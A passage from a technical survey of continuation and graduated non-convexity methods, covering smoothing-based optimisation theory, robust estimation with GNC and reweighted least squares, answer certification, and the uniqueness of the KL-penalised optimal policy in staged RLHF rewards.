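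for some positive μ₁ and μ₂. The first inequality, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, makes the slope nonzero wherever g is above its minimum, so there is no other stationary point at which to stop. The second makes the minimiser unique. They also assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate. The width may now shrink by any fixed factor γ between ½ and 1, and the minimiser may move by at most (1 − γ)s per stage.

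Their example is x²/2 + ζ sin²x, a bowl with ripples of height ζ. They report that it is σ-nice for ζ < 0.5 and satisfies the weaker condition for ζ < 6.37. The function is convex for ζ < 0.5. A direct calculation from the definition extends the σ-nice range to about 0.8, but the function still has only one minimum there. Further minima appear at ζ ≈ 2.3, so the weaker condition covers some functions with suboptimal local minima.

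It still excludes both test functions. The permitted movements again add up to s, so the jump between the dips still breaks the first condition. The tilted well, averaged over a radius of 0.5, has a hump 1.28 from its minimiser, and no other stationary point is allowed within 1.5.

The ripple example also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because its minimum stays at zero for every amount of smoothing. Rastrigin's function, a standard test with many local minima, is also symmetric about zero. In one dimension it is x² − 10 cos(2πx) + 10. Sato and Iiduka (2025), in *Explicit and Implicit Graduated Optimization in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that it belongs to another relaxed class, "new σ-nice". This class requires the blurred function to be strongly convex over a radius somewhat larger than s around the true minimum. Their proof starts at a width of 0.25 and uses a convex region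 with a radius of about 0.25, where the original function is already convex. The proof therefore covers only starting points from which plain gradient descent would succeed.

Gaussian smoothing multiplies the cosine term in Rastrigin's function by e^(−2π²s²). A factor of π is missing from this exponent partway through the proof. With the correct exponent, the blurred function is convex everywhere once s exceeds about 0.52, and its minimum is exactly at zero. One could therefore minimise it at that width and switch straight to the original function. But the new condition fails as s decreases. At s = 0.4, for instance, the blurred function is convex only within 0.27 of zero.

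The same paper tests continuation on 16 benchmark functions in 50 dimensions. Continuation clearly beat a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation on several of them. Most of the functions have their minimum at the origin, in the middle of the search range, and a symmetric blur often leaves such a minimum in place, so they are a weak test of whether continuation can follow a minimum that moves.

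### Gradient noise as smoothing

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from a small batch of training examples, so its steps are noisy. Sato and Iiduka argue that this noise smooths the loss without any extra computation. Write η for the learning rate, b for the batch size and τ for the typical size of the noise in a single example's gradient. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise to about τ/√b. Let y be the point that an exact gradient step would have reached. Since the actual step lands at y − ηω, where ω is the noise, the next gradient is on average the gradient of E[f(y − ηω)]. This is f blurred at a width of about

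s = ητ/√b

Halving the learning rate or quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the width of the blur. On this view, lowering the learning rate during training, as is common, is a form of continuation. This view would also explain why large-batch training tends to end in sharp minima, since the blur is too narrow to remove them.

The equivalence holds only on average, and the derivation assumes the noise has the same distribution throughout training. The convergence theorem also has a gap. Each stage has to bring the blurred loss within μ₂s²/2 of its minimum, but a constant learning rate leaves a residual error that never disappears. For noise with finite variance, the formulas as printed make this residual at least eight times the target and the prescribed number of steps negative. With explicit smoothing, a learning rate that decays within each stage avoids the problem.

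In Sato and Iiduka's later paper, implicit smoothing worked better than explicit smoothing. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11.2 million parameters, on CIFAR100 images. Adding explicit noise to the weights and reducing it every epoch did not lower the loss significantly, and the results matched ordinary training only when the noise was close to zero. Sato and Iiduka suggest that explicit smoothing may not work in very high dimensions. Implicit smoothing, by lowering the learning rate or increasing the batch size during training, gave a lower loss and higher test accuracy than keeping both constant. But less noise late in training also lets the search settle closer to whatever minimum it has found, so this comparison does not show that the schedule led to a better basin.

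### Problems with only one solution

Baayen and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to constrained problems and does not involve smoothing. They solve these problems by an interior-point method, in which a logarithmic penalty keeps the variables away from their bounds and its weight gradually falls to zero. The theorem assumes that the objective is convex and the constraints are linear at t = 0, that no feasible point is singular for any t or any positive penalty weight, and that the feasible points form one connected set. Under these assumptions, the penalised problem has at most one solution at every t, and that solution is its global optimum.

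The proof tracks the eigenvalues of the Hessian in the directions that the constraints allow. These are all positive at t = 0. They change continuously and can never be zero, so they stay positive at every feasible point for every t, and every solution is a strict local minimum. If there were two solutions, a path of feasible points would connect them, and the objective would reach a maximum along it that is higher than both ends. In one dimension, this contradicts the positive curvature. In more dimensions, the highest point of an arbitrary path need not be stationary, so the printed proof needs one more step, which is to choose the path whose highest point is as low as possible. This step works as long as the objective rises towards the edges of the feasible set.

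This theorem requires an invertible Hessian at every feasible point, including points the search never visits, whereas Mobahi and Fisher's condition for a continuous path concerns the Hessian only along that path. The tilted well fails this requirement because its curvature is zero at x = ±0.58 for every tilt. Any smooth function of one variable with two minima has a point of zero curvature between them. Without constraints, positive curvature at every point makes the target convex, and ordinary descent would find its minimum from any start. With curved constraints, the target can be non-convex in the usual sense, but it still has no second minimum.

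So the theorem excludes the problems for which people usually want annealing. In practice, it is useful for proving that an answer is globally optimal. The water authority for the Dutch canal system in the last section uses the method every day, but showing that the theorem's hypotheses hold there requires a lengthy analysis of the water equations. If the feasible set is not connected, the path still leads to a single, well-defined local optimum, but another part of the set may contain a better one.

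### A bound on the final value

Mobahi and Fisher took a different approach and bounded how high the final value can be, without requiring it to be the lowest. For Gaussian smoothing their bound has the form

f(x̂) ≤ w₁f† + w₂√α

where x̂ is the end of the path and f† is the minimum of the first blurred function. The weights w₁ and w₂ do not depend on f. The quantity α, which they call the "optimization complexity", adds up the squared strength of every frequency in f and gives high frequencies exponentially more weight. A rougher function has a higher α and hence a weaker guarantee. For a sum of Gaussian bumps, α has an explicit formula, so one can compute the bound without running the algorithm.

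The derivation starts with how the height of the path changes. The slope in x is zero at every point of the path, so to first order the height changes only because the smoothing changes, not because x moves. Gaussian blurring obeys the heat equation, so the height changes with s at a rate of s times the sum of the curvatures. Mobahi and Fisher bound that sum from below using the current height and α, then integrate along the path.

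The theorem assumes that the path exists and that f has an ordinary Fourier transform. The tilted well fails the second assumption because it grows without limit. The dips satisfy both, but the result is uninformative because, starting from s = 2, the best choice of the free constants gives an upper bound of about +0.8 for a function that is nowhere above zero. For a path of minima, the heat equation alone gives a tighter bound. The curvatures at a minimum are not negative, so its height cannot rise as s decreases, and the search must end at or below the first blurred minimum, here −0.23. It actually ends at −0.5, while the global minimum is −1.

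Mobahi and Fisher's bound also does not get closer to the global minimum when the algorithm runs longer or takes smaller steps. Hazan and colleagues point out that the objective fixes the bound's precision, whereas their own guarantee can be made arbitrarily precise. The difference comes from the assumptions, since Mobahi and Fisher's theorem allows overtaking, which σ-niceness rules out.

### Cooling slowly enough for the deepest trap

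Hajek's theorem on simulated annealing, from *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, also covers the dips if we replace the line with a fine grid. When the temperature at step t is c/log(1 + t), the theorem requires c to be at least D, the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global. A minimum's depth is the smallest climb the search needs to reach a lower point.

A rough calculation explains the threshold. At temperature T, the chance of climbing out of a trap of depth D in a given step is about e^(−D/T), which becomes (1 + t)^(−D/c) on the logarithmic schedule. If c ≥ D, the sum of these chances over all steps is infinite, and the search always gets another chance to escape. If c < D, the sum is finite, and the search may stay in the trap forever.

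For the dips, the trap is the wide dip, and leaving it takes a climb of 0.5, so c must be at least 0.5. With c = 0.25, the chances of making that climb at each step after the first add up to only about 0.64 over an infinite run. For the tilted well, the trap is the minimum at 0.88, which has a depth of about 0.08. The depth of the global minimum doesn't affect the required c in either case. The theorem holds without a convex starting problem or a continuous path, and it allows overtaking because the search can always go back over the hump. However, the search needs time to do this, and the theorem gives no useful error bound for a fixed number of steps.

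### Amplifying the best values before smoothing

Gaussian smoothing fails on the dips because the wide one has more area. *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing*, cited in the last section for its power transformation, also gives an exponential version. Let v = −f, so that the dips become peaks of height 1 and 0.5. The method blurs e^(Nv) instead of v and looks for the maximum. Suppose v is continuous on a closed and bounded region and has one clearly separated global maximum. The paper proves that, for any fixed s, a large enough N places every stationary point of the blurred function close to that maximum. Any local search on the blurred function then ends near the global maximum, so no path is needed. Both test functions satisfy the hypotheses on a bounded interval.

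We can estimate how large N must be for the dips. When N is large, nearly all the area under a peak of e^(Nv) comes from points close to its top, where v is almost a parabola. Replacing v by that parabola is Laplace's approximation. It gives the narrow peak an area of 0.1e^N √(2π/N) and the wide one √2 · e^(N/2) √(2π/N). The factor √2 appears because the lower peak has only half as much curvature as a peak of the same width and height 1. When the blur is much wider than both peaks, the one with more area dominates. The narrow peak has more area when

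e^(N/2) > √2/0.1 ≈ 14.1

which means N > 5.3. In d dimensions, with round peaks, the right-hand side becomes 14.1^d and the threshold becomes 5.3d, or 53 in ten dimensions. Summing the exact areas instead gives 5.1 and about 54, so the approximation is good in both cases.

Even with an exponent of 53, an algorithm has to estimate the blurred function from random samples. At s = 2, the starting width in the earlier example, a one-dimensional search midway between the peaks draws about one sample in 40 within 0.1 of the top of the narrow peak. In ten dimensions, the probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ even if the search is centred exactly on that peak. At a billion samples per second, the first hit would take more than a year on average. Until then, the estimated gradient reflects almost only the wide peak, so the search goes there, even though the theorem holds for the exact blurred function.

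*Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing* gives a convergence rate of order d²s⁴/ε² steps, but the constants include a bound on the squared gradient estimate that grows like e^(2N) when the best value is 1. For N = 53 this is about 10⁴⁶. Subtracting 1 from v, so that the best value is zero, removes this factor, but the blurred narrow peak is then only about 2 × 10⁻²² high. The squared gradient is therefore below any ordinary tolerance everywhere, and the algorithm can satisfy its stopping criterion without moving. The hardness argument in the last section gives reason to expect a large difficulty of some kind for a method with such mild hypotheses.

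The same exponential appears in simulated annealing. At a fixed temperature T, simulated annealing in the long run visits each point in proportion to e^(−f/T), which is e^(Nv) with N = 1/T. In ten dimensions, it therefore favors the narrow dip only at temperatures below about 1/53. Reaching that temperature on the logarithmic schedule with c = 0.5 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ steps.

*Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* proposes smoothing in the space of probabilities, which can use this distribution too. The method blurs e^(−f/T) and takes −T times the logarithm of the result. The slope of the new function is again an average of the original slopes, but each nearby point is now weighted by e^(−f/T) as well as by its closeness. The logarithm keeps the slopes from becoming tiny and does not move the optimum, so the thresholds of 5.3 and 53 still apply. It cannot help with the missing samples, because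 a point that the algorithm never draws gets no weight, however low f is there.

*Progressive Power Homotopy for Non-convex Optimization* (Xu, 2026) combines amplification with continuation by raising N while lowering s. The method is meant for objectives that average over training examples, and it applies the exponential to each example's score before averaging. This can change which solution is best. Suppose that model A scores 0.9 on every example, while model B scores 1 on one example in a hundred and 0 on the rest. A has a far higher average, but after amplification the averages are e^(0.9N) for A and about 0.01e^N for B, so B wins once N exceeds 46. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the model with the best average is also the only one with the best possible score on its most favourable examples.

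Xu's main experiment does not satisfy this assumption, but the method still does well there. The task is phase retrieval, which means recovering a vector from measurements whose signs are missing. With 400 measurements and 100 unknowns, the method succeeded in 92% of runs, compared with 56% for the best of six rivals. With 150 unknowns, it succeeded in 73% of runs, compared with 6% for the best rival. It also reached a lower loss than the rivals in small neural networks with one unit too few to fit the data exactly, but had no significant advantage over most of them when the networks had exactly enough units.

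The assumption fails in phase retrieval because every candidate vector fits some possible measurements almost perfectly, so all candidates have the same best-case score. The success probably has another explanation. If r is the error on one measurement, the amplified score is e^(−Nr²), which is close to 1 for a good fit and close to 0 for a bad one. Its average is roughly the fraction of measurements that a candidate fits well, and without noise only the true vector, or its negative, fits them all. Robust estimation deliberately uses objectives of this kind, which barely change as a bad fit gets worse, so that a few wildly wrong measurements have little effect on the answer.

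## Graduated non-convexity in robust estimation

Robust estimation means fitting a model to data when many of the data points are wrong. The wrong points are called outliers and the rest inliers. For example, a robot can work out how far it has turned by matching points between two laser scans, but some of the matches will be false. The usual method, least squares, minimises the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is the difference between a measurement and the model's prediction. One residual of 100 then counts as much as 10,000 residuals of 1, so a few false matches can ruin the estimate.

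Graduated non-convexity (GNC) is a common way to deal with outliers. *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (Yang, Antonante and colleagues, 2020) presents a general-purpose version that needs no initial guess, and later work in robotics builds on it. The method works well in experiments but has no general guarantee, and both facts are easy to see in examples with a single unknown.

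### Costs that stop growing

The remedy for outliers is a cost that levels off for large residuals, as in the phase retrieval example. A convex cost can't do this, because its slope never decreases as the residual grows. The convex Huber cost grows in proportion to the residual instead of its square, but Yang and colleagues note that it is still sensitive to gross outliers. Ignoring outliers altogether requires a non-convex cost, which usually has poor local minima.

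A popular choice is the Geman–McClure cost, c²r²/(c² + r²), where r is the residual and c is the largest error one expects from an inlier. It behaves like r² near zero and never exceeds c². GNC embeds it in the family

ρ_μ(r) = μc²r² / (μc² + r²)

At μ = 1 this is the target, and as μ grows it approaches the ordinary squared residual. It is convex only for |r| < c√(μ/3), so every term is convex over the range of possible residuals once μ is at least 3R²/c², where R is the largest possible value of |r|.

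The parameters μ and c enter the formula only through the product μc², so each intermediate stage uses the same robust cost with a looser tolerance, c√μ in place of c. Almost any error counts as normal in the early stages, and the tolerance then tightens.

The truncated least-squares cost is r² up to |r| = c and exactly c² beyond. Its corner at c is what makes it non-convex, so its GNC family replaces the corner with an arc:

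- r², if r² ≤ c²μ/(μ + 1)
- 2c|r|√(μ(μ + 1)) − μ(c² + r²), if r² lies between c²μ/(μ + 1) and c²(μ + 1)/μ
- c², for larger r²

The arc has curvature −2μ. Here μ increases instead of decreasing, from near zero, where the arc is almost straight, until the arc shrinks back to the corner. Blake and Zisserman's original algorithm for the breakable string uses the same three-piece shape.

### One weight per data point

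A cost of this kind is awkward for existing software, most of which solves least-squares problems. Black–Rangarajan duality, which its two authors published in 1996, turns one into the other. Let φ(z) be the cost written as a function of the squared residual z = r². If φ is concave, with slope 1 at z = 0 and a slope that falls to zero for large z, then minimising the robust cost over the model x is equivalent to minimising

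Σ [wᵢrᵢ² + Φ(wᵢ)]

over both x and a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each point. The function Φ is a penalty for reducing a weight, and its form depends on the cost.

This works because a concave curve lies below all its tangents and touches each of them, so its height at z is the lowest height of any tangent there. A tangent with slope w has the form wz + Φ(w), and choosing the lowest tangent means choosing the weight. For the Geman–McClure family, Φ(w) = μc²(1 − √w)². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

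w = (μc² / (μc² + r²))²

and substituting this weight back gives ρ_μ(r) exactly. With μ = c = 1, a point with a residual of 1 gets a weight of 1/4, and a point with a residual of 10 gets about 1/10,000.

With the weights fixed, the penalties are constants, and the remaining problem is ordinary weighted least squares. With the model fixed, each weight has a formula of its own. Yang and colleagues alternate between the two:

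1. Give every point a weight of 1 and solve the least-squares problem.
2. Find the largest residual, r_max, and set μ = 2r_max²/c².
3. Compute a new weight for each point from its residual.
4. Solve the weighted least-squares problem.
5. Divide μ by 1.4 and go back to step 3, stopping when μ falls below 1.

For truncated least squares, μ starts at c²/(2r_max² − c²) and grows by a factor of 1.4 at each iteration until the weighted sum of squared residuals converges.

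Repeating steps 3 and 4 at a fixed μ is the classical method of iteratively reweighted least squares. *Implementing Robust M-Estimators with Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither step can raise the cost, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. GNC is meant to remove that dependence.

The problem can still be non-convex at the start of the annealing. The starting value of μ is lower than the 3r_max²/c² that would make every term convex at the first estimate. When the unknown is a rotation, even plain least squares is also non-convex, because the average of two rotations is generally not a rotation. Yang and colleagues therefore use solvers that find the global minimum of the weighted problem.

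### Two examples with one unknown

Suppose the unknown is a single number x and each data point measures it directly. Step 4 is then a weighted average. We set c = 1 and use the Geman–McClure cost.

In the first example, three points are at 0 and the others are at 4, 6, 8 and 10. The target cost is lowest near x = 0, where it is about 3.9. The mean is 4, so the largest residual is 6 and μ starts at 72. The table shows the estimate at each μ, first when we repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimate settles, and then when we do them only once, as Yang and colleagues do.

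| μ | Estimate, repeated until settled | Estimate, one reweighting per μ |
|---|---|---|
| start | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 72 | 3.61 | 3.82 |
| 51.4 | 3.44 | 3.69 |
| 36.7 | 3.14 | 3.58 |
| 26.2 | 2.41 | 3.46 |
| 18.7 | 1.33 | 3.36 |
| 13.4 | 0.74 | 3.29 |
| 9.6 | 0.41 | 3.27 |
| 6.8 | 0.23 | 3.36 |
| 4.9 | 0.13 | 3.58 |
| 3.5 | 0.07 | 3.89 |
| 2.5 | 0.04 | 4.09 |
| 1.8 | 0.02 | 4.14 |
| 1.3 | 0.01 | 4.11 |

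The full version finds the optimum. At μ = 72, the first reweighting gives the point at 10 a weight of only 0.44, so the average moves left. This increases the residuals of the points at 8 and 6, which then lose weight too. No position is close to all the outliers, so they cannot keep the estimate near them.

The version with one reweighting per μ ends near 4.1, where the target cost is about 5.5. The estimate starts in the right direction but falls behind around μ = 26, where the minimum moves quickly and a single reweighting covers only about a tenth of the remaining distance to it. Between μ = 13.4 and μ = 9.6, a second minimum forms near the point at 4, and by μ = 6.8 the estimate is in its basin. Starting from the mean and reweighting at μ = 1 throughout leads to the same poor minimum, so the gradual schedule gained nothing in this case. Reweighting more times at each stage would fix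 this, as would dividing μ by a factor much smaller than 1.4.

In the second example, four points are at 0 and the others are at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The target cost is about 4.9 at x = 0 and about 6.5 at x = 8, so 0 is again the better answer. The mean is 4.44 and μ starts at 61.7. With full repetition of the reweighting at each μ, the estimate moves to 4.96, 5.70, 6.56, 7.09, 7.41 and 7.60, and finally to 7.98. With one reweighting per μ, it ends near 7.7.

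More computation doesn't help this time, because the failure is overtaking, as in the tilted well. At the start the tolerance c√μ is about 7.9, wide enough for the five points between 6 and 10 to count as one group. The four points at 0 agree exactly, but at that tolerance this makes little difference, and the broad group has one more member. Fitting the four points at 0 gives the lower cost only once μ falls below about 9, when the tolerance is about 3. By then the estimate is already above 7.6, in a minimum that never disappears.

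The first example has 57% outliers and the second has 56%, but the outliers are arranged differently.

### What Blake and Zisserman proved

The original GNC algorithm has stronger theory behind it, for a narrower problem. The string has a height uᵢ at each position i and should stay close to the data dᵢ. Its energy is

F = Σ(uᵢ − dᵢ)² + Σ g(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

where g(t) is λ²t² up to a ceiling α. A link between neighbouring positions breaks when stretching it would cost more than α. The constant λ sets the stiffness, and also the distance over which one part of the string affects another.

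Blake and Zisserman make the first stage convex by balancing curvatures. The data term has curvature 2 in every direction, and they calculate that the sum stays convex as long as no link term has curvature below −1/2, so they replace the corner of g with an arc of curvature −1/2. A parameter p then falls from 1 towards 0. The arc's curvature is −1/(2p), so the arc gets sharper and shorter as p falls.

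When a jump in the data is much farther than λ from any other, they showed that the algorithm finds the exact minimum. All the heights then depend only on the size of the string's jump. As p falls, it reaches a value at which the arc's downward curvature exactly cancels the upward curvature of the rest of the energy. The energy along the arc is then a straight line, and the estimate moves to the lower end. The approximate energy never exceeds the true energy and equals it at both ends of the arc, so the lower end is also the global minimum of the true energy.

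Two jumps close together can interact. The algorithm still gives the right answer in most cases, but fails in a small range where both jumps are near the height at which breaking the string becomes worthwhile. Blake and Zisserman considered these failures unimportant in practice, but concluded that there is "no point in looking for a general proof of correctness".

They also considered changing λ gradually instead of p, which would have produced reconstructions at every scale in a single run. This didn't work, because it suppressed jumps at the coarser scales when α was fixed and produced too many jumps when the detection threshold was fixed.

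Later tests showed errors on quite simple data. *Graduated Non-Convexity by Smoothness Focusing* (Nielsen, 1993) compared the algorithm with a version that blurs g with a Gaussian. On a noisy signal with a slope and a step, Blake and Zisserman's version broke the string in two more places, and the Gaussian version's final energy was 12% lower. Nielsen then used 20-point signals with a constant slope and increased the slope with each run. Blake and Zisserman's version generally began to break the string too early and the Gaussian version too late, so neither always found the lowest energy. Nielsen suggests that the early breaks occur because Blake and Zisserman's arcs have the critical curvature over wide intervals, where the energy can be almost flat, so the search may end up at either end more or less at random.

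### How many outliers GNC tolerates

Yang and colleagues tested both cost families on four kinds of problem. Two were registration problems, which involve finding the rotation and translation that align a cloud of points with another cloud or with a surface model. The third, pose graph optimisation, reconstructs a robot's route from measurements of its movement between pairs of positions. The outliers in this problem were false reports that the robot had returned to an earlier place. The fourth, shape alignment, finds the position of a known object, such as a car, in a single photograph. The main competing method was RANSAC, which fits the model to many small random subsets of the data and keeps the fit that agrees with the most points.

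| Problem | Outliers GNC tolerated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning two point clouds | more than 80%, failing at 90% | RANSAC also failed at 90%, and at 80% took about ten times as long |
| Aligning points with a surface | 80% | RANSAC failed at 50% |
| Robot route, Intel data | 70–80% | errors of specialised local methods grew steadily |
| Robot route, CSAIL data | 90%, with truncated least squares | truncated least squares did best |
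| Shape alignment | 70% | RANSAC failed at 60% |

These are good results, but Yang and colleagues generated the outliers at random. Random outliers rarely agree with one another, so they resemble the scattered points of the first example more than the group in the second. The experiments also measured the distance from the true position, which is what users care about, but a small distance doesn't show that the algorithm minimised the robust cost. Yang and colleagues say they can't guarantee global optimality, and they left conditions for it to future work.

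Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) review the literature since then in *Advances in Global Solvers for 3D Vision* and give more cautious numbers. They consider GNC reliable with up to 30–50% outliers, and write that it often comes close to the global optimum in practice but offers no guarantee in advance. They write that it may fail when outliers exceed 50%, when they cluster near the inliers, or when μ changes too fast. The second example above has a majority of outliers and a cluster among them, although the cluster is some distance from the inliers. The first example shows how the speed of the schedule can matter.

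Guarantees exist for restricted kinds of data. Peng, Kümmerle and Vidal (2023), in *On the Convergence of IRLS and Its Variants in Outlier-Robust Estimation*, built GNC into iteratively reweighted least squares and proved that the resulting method converges, and that it converges to the true parameters in robust regression with a constant fraction of outliers. *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) has a similar result for the non-convex problem of finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains the inliers. One of its conditions limits the share of outliers near certain lower-dimensional sets. This excludes outliers that line up in a misleading way, much as σ-niceness excludes functions whose minima jump.

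The alternatives that do have general guarantees need much more computation. Branch and bound divides the possible answers into regions and discards those that provably can't contain the best one. Zhao and colleagues put its practical limit at about 20 measurements, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, while GNC handles thousands. Even GNC can be too slow for a robot that has to update its map as it moves. *TACO* (2026), which presents a method for that purpose, describes GNC as better at filtering outliers than direct minimisation of the robust cost, but more suitable for offline work.

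### Checking the answer afterwards

Even if we can't guarantee in advance that the algorithm will find a global minimum, we may still be able to check its answer afterward. The check requires a lower bound, a number that the objective can't go below for any x. If the objective's value at the answer equals the bound, the answer is a global minimum, however the algorithm found it.

Blake and Zisserman already had such a test. Their convex energy F* is never above the true energy F. Suppose u* minimises F*, and F*(u*) = F(u*). Then for every other u,

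F(u*) = F*(u*) ≤ F*(u) ≤ F(u)

so u* is also the global minimum of F, and the later stages are unnecessary. The test succeeds when no link ends up on the arc, where the two energies differ. For a single clean step it fails if the height is within a factor of about √(2λ) of the detection threshold. With λ = 8 this means anything from a quarter of the threshold to four times the threshold, so the test often can't decide when the string is stiff.

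Current methods get their bounds from semidefinite relaxation. Many problems in robotics involve finding a matrix X that minimises a quadratic cost ⟨Q, XXᵀ⟩ subject to quadratic constraints ⟨Aᵢ, XXᵀ⟩ = bᵢ, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products of two matrices. The constraints might, for example, require part of X to be a rotation. The relaxation replaces XXᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix Z (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues). The relaxed problem is convex, and because it allows more candidates, its minimum is no higher than the original.

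It isn't always necessary to solve the relaxed problem directly. Suppose a local search has found a candidate X̂, together with multipliers λᵢ that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. Form the matrix

S = Q + Σ λᵢAᵢ

If S has no negative eigenvalue, then ⟨S, XXᵀ⟩ ≥ 0 for every X, so the cost is at least −Σλᵢbᵢ for any X that satisfies the constraints. The first-order conditions give SX̂ = 0, so the candidate X̂ attains this bound and is globally optimal.

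A failed check is harder to interpret, because when S has a negative eigenvalue, the candidate may be wrong or the relaxation may be too loose to prove it right. When the check fails, Xu and colleagues add a dimension to the search and continue in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector.

Their method, Certi-GNC, applies this check at every stage of GNC, but it certifies only step 4, the weighted least-squares problem with the current weights. It doesn't certify the weights, which depend on the whole path so far. In the second example above, step 4 is a weighted average, so the algorithm solves it exactly every time. Every stage would pass the check, but the estimate would still end near 8 instead of 0.

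The same distinction matters for the number of reweightings. Xu and colleagues also reweight only once per μ, and argue that a globally optimal solution at each stage makes refinement unnecessary. But the first example above is also solved globally at each stage, and it still falls behind because its weights are out of date.

Certifying the weighted problem is still useful when that problem is hard. Xu and colleagues compared Certi-GNC, started at random, with a version of GNC that uses local search at each stage. They ran ten trials for each setting, with 10%, 20% and 30% outliers. When the task was to estimate a robot's route, local search was about as accurate as Certi-GNC if it started from a good initial guess based on the robot's motion sensors, although its results varied more. When the robot also had to locate landmarks, Certi-GNC was consistently more accurate, though it was also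 slower.

In theory, the relaxation should be exact when the noise is small, but outliers violate that condition. In the trials that Xu and colleagues plotted, the gap between the cost and the certificate's bound was larger at first and approached zero by the last stage, once the weights had separated outliers from inliers. A gap of zero shows that the route is optimal for those final weights, but a different route might have a lower robust cost with other weights.

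Certifying the whole answer requires relaxing the robust problem itself, including the choice of inliers. Zhao and colleagues describe such a relaxation for estimating a rotation, and it provably recovers the global optimum even with a large fraction of outliers. They recommend using GNC to find a candidate quickly, then a relaxation of the robust problem to certify it. The strongest general relaxations are practical only for about 100 measurements, so this check takes too much computation for many of the large problems where people use GNC.

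### Adaptive schedules

The algorithm of Yang and colleagues uses the same factor of 1.4 for every problem, and many later papers try to replace it. Le and Zach (2020), in *A Graduated Filter Method for Large Scale Robust Estimation*, show how a fixed schedule can go wrong in bundle adjustment, which reconstructs a scene and the camera positions from many photographs. In one example, a schedule with two levels did no better than reweighting without continuation, while a schedule with five levels wasted iterations.

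One approach is to measure convexity directly. *Adaptive Annealing for Robust Geometric Estimation* reports that fixed schedules do not reliably converge to the global minimum, and it sets the pace of annealing by checking whether the Hessian's eigenvalues are all still positive. Its successor, *Adaptive Annealing for Robust Averaging* (Sidhartha and Govindu, 2024), addresses problems with many unknowns linked in a network, where earlier adaptive methods were too slow.

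In *Efficient Graduated Non-Convexity for Pose Graph Optimization*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2023) calculate the point beyond which convexity is no longer guaranteed, and skip the redundant stages before it. *Adaptive Graduated Non-Convexity for Pose Graph Optimization* (2023) observes that equal changes in μ don't produce equal changes in non-convexity, so earlier schedules added very little non-convexity at first and a great deal towards the end. It instead chooses steps that make non-convexity grow linearly. In *SAC-GNC*, Piedade, Chitturi and colleagues (2025) use sample consensus, the idea behind RANSAC, to adapt the schedule.

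All these methods can save time, and they may prevent the kind of lag that caused the first example to fail. They can't help with the second example if they only control how fast a single μ falls, because the path leads to 8 at any speed. Raising μ again, as in the similar trick that worked in the tilted well, wouldn't help either, because the estimate would move back along the same path towards the mean and return to 8 when μ fell.

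Le and Zach give each data point its own scale and solve for the scales together with the model, requiring only that every scale reach 1 by the end. A scale can rise or fall along the way, so the search isn't confined to a single path. In one reconstruction of Trafalgar Square, their method brought 69.1% of the image points within one pixel of their predicted positions, compared with 68.3% for GNC with a fixed schedule and 50.9% for plain reweighting. The constraint ensures that the search ends on the true objective, but it doesn't guarantee the global minimum. Le and Zach claim only a competitive local minimum.

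## What changing the reward in stages does to the optimal policy

Developers who train a language model on one reward after another might expect the guarantees of continuation to carry over. The argument has five premises:

1. The rewards form a continuous family that leads from the first reward to the last.
2. Training solves the first stage.
3. For every reward in the family there is exactly one optimal policy, and it moves continuously as the reward changes.
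4. Training stays near the optimal policy as it moves.
5. The last reward is the faithful objective.

If all five hold, training ends near the best policy for the faithful objective. The last two depend on how real training runs and reward models behave. We can test the first three with algebra if we assume that every stage finds its exact optimum.

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat*, make much the same argument for simulated dogfights between unmanned aircraft. The original reward depends mainly on who wins, so an untrained agent rarely receives a useful signal. They add a reward for good angles and distances and fade it out in steps, starting each step from the policy learned in the previous one. Their theorems state that a path connects the solution with the added reward to the solution of the original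 task, and that the method converges to the latter. In tests, their agent won 67% of its fights on average against agents trained with only the original reward or only the combined one.

Such theorems need further conditions, as the tilted well shows. Suppose a policy outputs a single number x and the true reward is −(x⁴/4 − x²/2 + 0.2x). Adding a reward of 1.2x and fading it out is the same as raising h from −1 to 0.2. As before, the search ends at x = 0.88 instead of the true optimum, x = −1.09. Premise 3 fails here because the optimal x jumps from 1 to −1 when h passes zero.

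### The optimum under a KL penalty

In RLHF, by contrast, the policy is a probability distribution over answers and pays a KL penalty. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all answers y. To find its maximum, define a new policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the reference policy cancels and leaves

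J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). The objective is also concave in the probabilities, so it has no poor local optima.

Premise 2 therefore holds in principle for any first reward. But nobody can evaluate the formula, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. So training has to approach π* by sampling.

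The formula also settles premise 3. If the reward of every answer changes by at most ε, both the exponential and Z change by at most a factor of exp(ε/β), so no probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2ε/β). *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a similar result for tasks with several steps and an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. The optimal policy is again unique and changes at most in proportion to the change in the reward. The paper recommends the bonus as a tie-breaker, because without regularisation a tiny change in reward can switch the optimal policy from one answer to another.

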